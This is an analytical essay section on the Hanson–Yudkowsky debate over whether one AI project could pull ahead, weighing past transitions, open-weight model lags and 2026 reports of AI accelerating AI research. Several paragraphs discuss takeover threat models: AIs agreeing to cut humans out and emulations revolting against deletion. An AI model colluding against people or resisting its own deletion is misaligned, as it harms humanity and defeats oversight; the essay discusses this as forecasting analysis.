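Shorter rounds can also help the leader. Suppose a round takes a month and rivals copy 40 percent of the lead in that time, so the lead shrinks. If the leader cuts the round to two weeks and rivals copy at the same speed, they copy only about 23 percent per round and the lead grows. Yudkowsky imagined emulations that run ten thousand times as fast as people, for which a head start of fifty minutes equals almost a year of work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all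 outcome more likely. But he gives this as one danger among several, and his mathematics models the growth of a single feedback loop, not a race.

Leaks also allow outsiders to attack a project as well as copy it. Hanson noted that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

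Rivals may also improve what they copy and pass it on, an important effect that the small model leaves out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this effect and defines a reproduction number much like Yudkowsky's k. The number compares how strongly better AI speeds up further AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder, and improvements compound when it exceeds 1. When labs exchange improvements, the group can pass 1 even though no single lab does. If each of two labs gets 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, neither could sustain growth alone, but together they reach 1.1.

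Burtsev also simulates three labs under different conditions. When they share little, the leader gradually pulls away, and the first lab takes about 6.1 years to go from his threshold for general AI to his threshold for superintelligence. When they share freely, that step takes about 2.8 years, even though he assumes 20 percent less research effort. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates. If the mechanism is real, the sharing Hanson recommends could keep AI projects level with one another but also speed up all of them, which would do little to help people who can't improve with them.

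### An even race can still leave people behind

In his second argument, Yudkowsky grants Hanson nearly everything, supposing that AIs of many designs do trade improvements and that each gets most of its progress from the others. Even then, he wrote, the humans "are not out of the woods". He called the barriers to sharing improvements large between AIs, "incredibly huge" between AIs and emulated humans, and essentially absolute between AIs and biological humans. Nobody designed the brain for upgrades, and a person can't install a better algorithm in it. In such an economy, people would be like a country that can't adopt new technology or receive investment.

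Economists might answer that, by David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky replied that trade takes effort and involves risk. Someone has to train a worker, check the results and trust the worker not to cheat, and this can outweigh what the worker adds. If an AI thought thousands of times faster than a person, it would not spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to one in return for a slow and probably wrong answer.

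Yudkowsky told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't race ahead of each other than that they wouldn't race ahead of humans as a group. If the AIs didn't value people, he said, they could gain by agreeing to cut humans out. Hanson disagreed, saying that large-scale cooperation depends on institutions such as property rights, which AIs would need to keep the peace among themselves. He thought it would be far from easy to exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. He also asked why anyone should assume that AIs would be wholly selfish unless specifically designed to be friendly.

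His reply gives AIs a reason not to attack people, but the reason may not be strong enough, since human societies have often protected their own members' property while taking it from outsiders. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, made a related objection to Hanson's picture of an economy of emulations in which humans live off their investments. Many emulations would face deletion whenever a better worker appeared, and Shulman doubted that they would accept this peacefully. If their owners could control them well enough to prevent a revolt, someone could use the same control to take over the world.

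None of Hanson's fifteen factors measures this danger, because they compare competitors with one another, and most people would be bystanders. The reader who feared irreversible damage more than a single winner called the worry about Friendliness "orthogonal" to, or independent of, the number of winners. This reader thought people were still barely safe because humans controlled every stage of technology, but that they would need a Friendly AI to guide much more powerful technology. Slower progress, in the reader's view, would only postpone that need.

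The two questions are somewhat related, however. Hanson thought the main problem with product friendliness was the few most overconfident project leaders, and a race with more projects has more leaders. If each leader independently had a 5 percent chance of fatally misjudging an AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 5 percent with one project and 64 percent with twenty. But a single rebellious AI is less dangerous if nineteen others are about as strong and don't join it.

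Hanson's remedy in "Wrapping Up" was liability. He compared AI developers to pit bull owners, who he thought should be allowed to keep their dogs only if they can pay for any harm the dogs do. Developers might have to buy insurance, and worried insurers would test the AIs and slow development where necessary. As Hanson understood him, Yudkowsky feared that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate the danger. Premiums would then be too low to restrain developers, and no insurer could compensate anyone after a disaster that left no survivors.

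## Whether first movers keep their lead, in past transitions and in AI today

Whether a leader pulls away depends largely on how fast others copy it, and in 2008 neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could measure that for AI. In June 2008, five months before "Friendliness Factors", Hanson published two posts on what he then called singularities, rare shifts to a much faster mode of growth. He asked how much the groups that led each past shift had gained over everyone else, and concluded that the gain had shrunk with each shift.

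### The record of past transitions

Hanson describes past transitions in *History of Transition Inequality* (2008). When many-celled organisms appeared, one lineage, probably a tiny one, came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, if not its mass. The human brain led to a similarly unequal outcome. At several points, at most a few thousand people became the ancestors of everyone now alive, and later waves of migrants out of Africa seem to have displaced earlier ones almost completely.

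Farmers gained less, since invading farmers in Europe, Africa and Bali seem to have supplied about 20 to 50 percent of the later population. The rest came from locals who learned to farm quickly enough to survive. For industry, Hanson starts from Western Europe, which had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500. He doubts that more than half of the people now alive descend from them, and concludes that they gained by a factor of less than 2.5 in number of descendants. His own figures give a limit of about 2.8 (50 divided by 18).

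That slip matters little, but Hanson also measures the last two transitions differently. For farming he gives only the invaders' final share, while for industry he compares a final share with a starting one. If farmers had grown from 2 to 35 percent of a region's people, their share would have risen more than 17-fold, which would support him, but he gives no starting share for farmers. The final shares alone are 20 to 50 percent for farmers and at most about 50 percent for Western Europeans, which shows no decline between farming and industry.

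There are also only four cases, with two nearly total leads followed by two partial ones. Even if the order were random, the two partial leads would come last one time in six.

The number of descendants is a poor measure of what a frightened competitor cares about. Hanson grants that Western Europe gained more in economic output than in descendants, and one commenter argued that inequality in power was what mattered. In 1900 Western European states ruled much of Africa and Asia without having replaced their inhabitants. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias thought the genes of the first farmers and industrialists were the wrong thing to count. Farming and industry spread as ideas and may have practically wiped out competing ideas. Hanson answered that he was asking whether the losers themselves would be wiped out, and that this was unlikely given history.

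### Why leads may have shrunk

Hanson offered three causes the next day in *Outside View of Singularity*, whose title refers to predicting from the statistics of similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. The causes were better sharing of information, wider interdependence, and fewer generations per doubling of the economy. The first two later became factors on his list.

That third cause works through reproduction. If a group with a new way of life raises 5 percent more children per generation than its neighbours, its size relative to theirs grows about 130-fold in 100 generations, but only about 1.6-fold in 10. If others always catch up within a fixed fraction of a doubling time, then the fewer generations a doubling time contains, the less time the first group has to displace them.

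For AI this cause would probably work in reverse. Hanson expected the economy to double every week to month after the next transition. If copying an AI takes an hour, a one-month doubling would span 720 generations, while today's world economy doubles in less than one human generation. Hanson conceded that this cause was sensitive to changes in generation times, and he relied more on the other two, which he thought came from robust trends.

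Commenters doubted that those trends would carry over to AI. One pointed out that rivals could usually work out how a farm or factory operated, but would find it very hard to reverse-engineer code that stayed on its owner's server. Another argued that neither sharing nor interdependence would restrain an AI that didn't need other thinkers. A third imagined a country that takes a generation to overcome its fear of a new technology. Such a delay didn't matter for farming and mattered little for industry, but it might leave the country hopelessly behind in AI. Hanson replied to one critic that people who prefer to reason from details always say the outside view neglects crucial information. That is true, but with four cases and one cause that may reverse, the details deserve considerable weight.

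### Inequality within an era

About three and a half years later, in *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson still held that first movers have gained less in recent transitions. But he added that between transitions, inequality among groups such as nations, cities and firms has increased, because larger groups have become feasible and their members succeed or fail together.

Hanson measures how unequal group sizes are with a "tail power", which describes how quickly groups become rarer as size increases. Groups twice as large are a quarter as common with a power of 2 and half as common with a power of 1, so a lower power means more inequality. The number of species per genus has long followed a power of about 2, while the sizes of today's nations, cities and firms follow a power of about 1.

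The distribution is even more unequal within single markets. Hanson cites a study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, each with at least 1 percent of its market. Among the 48 product categories with statistically significant estimates, 83 percent had powers below 1, meaning a few big brands held most of the market, though no brand held more than 75 percent.

The following calculation, which is not Hanson's, uses these powers to compare the leader with the runner-up. If sizes are drawn independently from such a distribution, there is a 50% chance that the largest is at least 1.4 times the second largest when the power is 2, at least twice when it is 1, and at least four times when it is one half. These ratios don't depend on the number of competitors.

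So a transition can spread its gains widely and still lead to an era in which a few groups hold most of what there is. Hanson expected such concentration in an economy of emulations, with most emulations copied from a few hundred people, though he thought no single person, firm or nation would hold more than a third of the total for its kind. The brand figures don't show whether the largest brands were also the first.

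### How lumpy is innovation?

Hanson's case against a sudden leap by one AI project depends heavily on innovation coming in many small pieces. He gave his evidence in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He says citations are spread across papers in about the same way in every academic field, with the most cited papers receiving a fairly small fraction of the total. Studies of innovation find many small improvements and a few bigger ones. He also recalls a record of the best locomotives from about 1800 on, in which the largest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work, which smooths progress further.

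But citations measure credit, and one paper with a thousand citations may have changed what engineers can build far more than ten papers with a hundred each did. The locomotive evidence is better because it measures performance. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but he thought it was no larger than other lumps in seventy years of computing.

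He also argued that because progress was smooth, human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast now looks wrong, since AI systems now prove major open conjectures in mathematics. But that doesn't show that progress was lumpy, because many small steps can also come quickly.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended something close to Yudkowsky's old picture in 2025. He doesn't expect large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, to reach superintelligence however much developers enlarge them. If a still undiscovered design gets there instead, earlier progress is a poor guide to how suddenly superintelligence will arrive. One reader who disagreed gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with little computing power would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of better-equipped groups. The reader gave roughly a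 10 percent chance of a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. The reader also took the huge investment in AI as evidence of about two to one against Byrnes's view, because investors would have little reason to spend so much before a sudden leap from obscurity.

### How the predictions looked in 2023

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) compared the debate's testable predictions with later events and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better overall. Yudkowsky was clearly right that Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, was a poor route to AI. By 2023, he also seemed right that AI would come before emulations.

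Hanson did better than Yudkowsky at predicting how much AI systems could share. Yudkowsky had expected two AIs to find each other's thoughts nearly unreadable. Developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the Transformer, so an improvement to it helped with speech, language and images. Engineers could even merge two image generators that shared a design and training data by averaging their internal numbers.

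The Transformer was a fairly lumpy innovation, so by Hanson's reasoning it should have put its inventors far ahead. But Google researchers published the design in 2017, and their rivals built on it.

Hanson also came out ahead on computing power in the 2023 assessment. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person. But the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and AI improvements nearly always depended on the increase. This makes it less likely that a small project will secretly leap ahead, but it favours whoever can afford the most computers.

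Yudkowsky drew a different lesson. He said in 2021 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier in the 2010s than the view he had defended to Hanson implied. He took this as a warning that events could be more extreme than his most confident claims. He had a point, since the record can count against his account of how AI would improve and still support his fear that it would improve quickly.

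### Leaks and standards among today's developers

In 2023 people did the sharing, and AIs were not yet independent enough to do it themselves. The most direct later measure of how fast rivals catch up is the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score to when the open model came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon Ergo 175. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the measured lag grows daily until a better open model arrives.

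Other estimates are less favorable to open models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at three months in 2025 and four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter lags probably overstate how much these models have caught up.

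Even ten months is a short lead compared with leads in farming or industry, which suggests that keeping code on a private server protects a leader less than the 2008 commenter expected. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers without needing access to its code. But the lag figures don't show whether followers copied or worked independently, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

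The leading labs also try to limit leaks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently thinks that rivals would copy what they learned, and that secrecy can still slow them down.

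### The gap between the top two

Hanson's list distinguishes the leader's margin over the average from its margin over the runner-up. In late November 2026 the margin over the runner-up looked very small, at least in mathematics. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), about four hours later according to a news report (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

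The theorem concerns the permanent, a number computed from a table of n rows and n columns. Any formula-like procedure that computes it using additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic proved that the number of steps must grow at least about as fast as exp((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic was slightly ahead in time, and its result was slightly stronger. Aaronson thought the methods looked similar, while 张 reports that the proofs differ at some key steps.

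Release times don't show when either company found its proof. OpenAI may have had one ready and published it after seeing Anthropic's, or knowing that a proof existed may have helped it finish. Either way, OpenAI had an almost equal result within hours. Aaronson also credits both companies with recently refuting another well-known conjecture in the field, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Unequal resources

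Unequal resources alone do not decide the race. The United States has restricted Chinese developers' access to the most advanced AI chips since 2022, and the largest American technology companies spend enormous sums on data centres. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on release on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53. Raschka finds Amazon's open model about three months behind Kimi, although Amazon has far more money than Moonshot.

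These scores compare only what companies have released. Labs with more computing power may have a larger lead in private, and a developer that copies well may need far less computing power than one that goes first. Money could also matter more over time. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and that revenue from AI brings further investment. Both are forms of cumulative advantage. The maker of an open model receives no payments or feedback when people run it on their own computers.

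### AI that speeds up its makers

Recursivity, the factor Yudkowsky stressed most, is no longer hypothetical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

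In November the company published a second study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on where its agents help and where they don't. Without human help, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. This unevenness limits the feedback, because tasks the agents can't do still take as long as before.

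METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated speedup is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis and falling to 1.4 times when the data include other labs' models. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

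In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November at under 4 percent. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

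A speedup of 70 percent is far more than Yudkowsky credited to Engelbart's team, but it isn't his multiplication factor k, because a lab can work 1.7 times as fast even if each gain leads to a smaller one. A speedup also doesn't widen a lab's lead if its rivals' agents help them just as much, and OpenAI's figures suggest that at least one rival also gets substantial help.

A rival can stay the same number of months behind the leader and still fall further behind in progress. Suppose a rival repeats everything the leader does three months later. If the leader's pace has doubled, those three months contain twice as much progress as before. Theft could close the gap much faster. If developers soon build an AI able to replace human researchers, Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training it, and possibly its weights.
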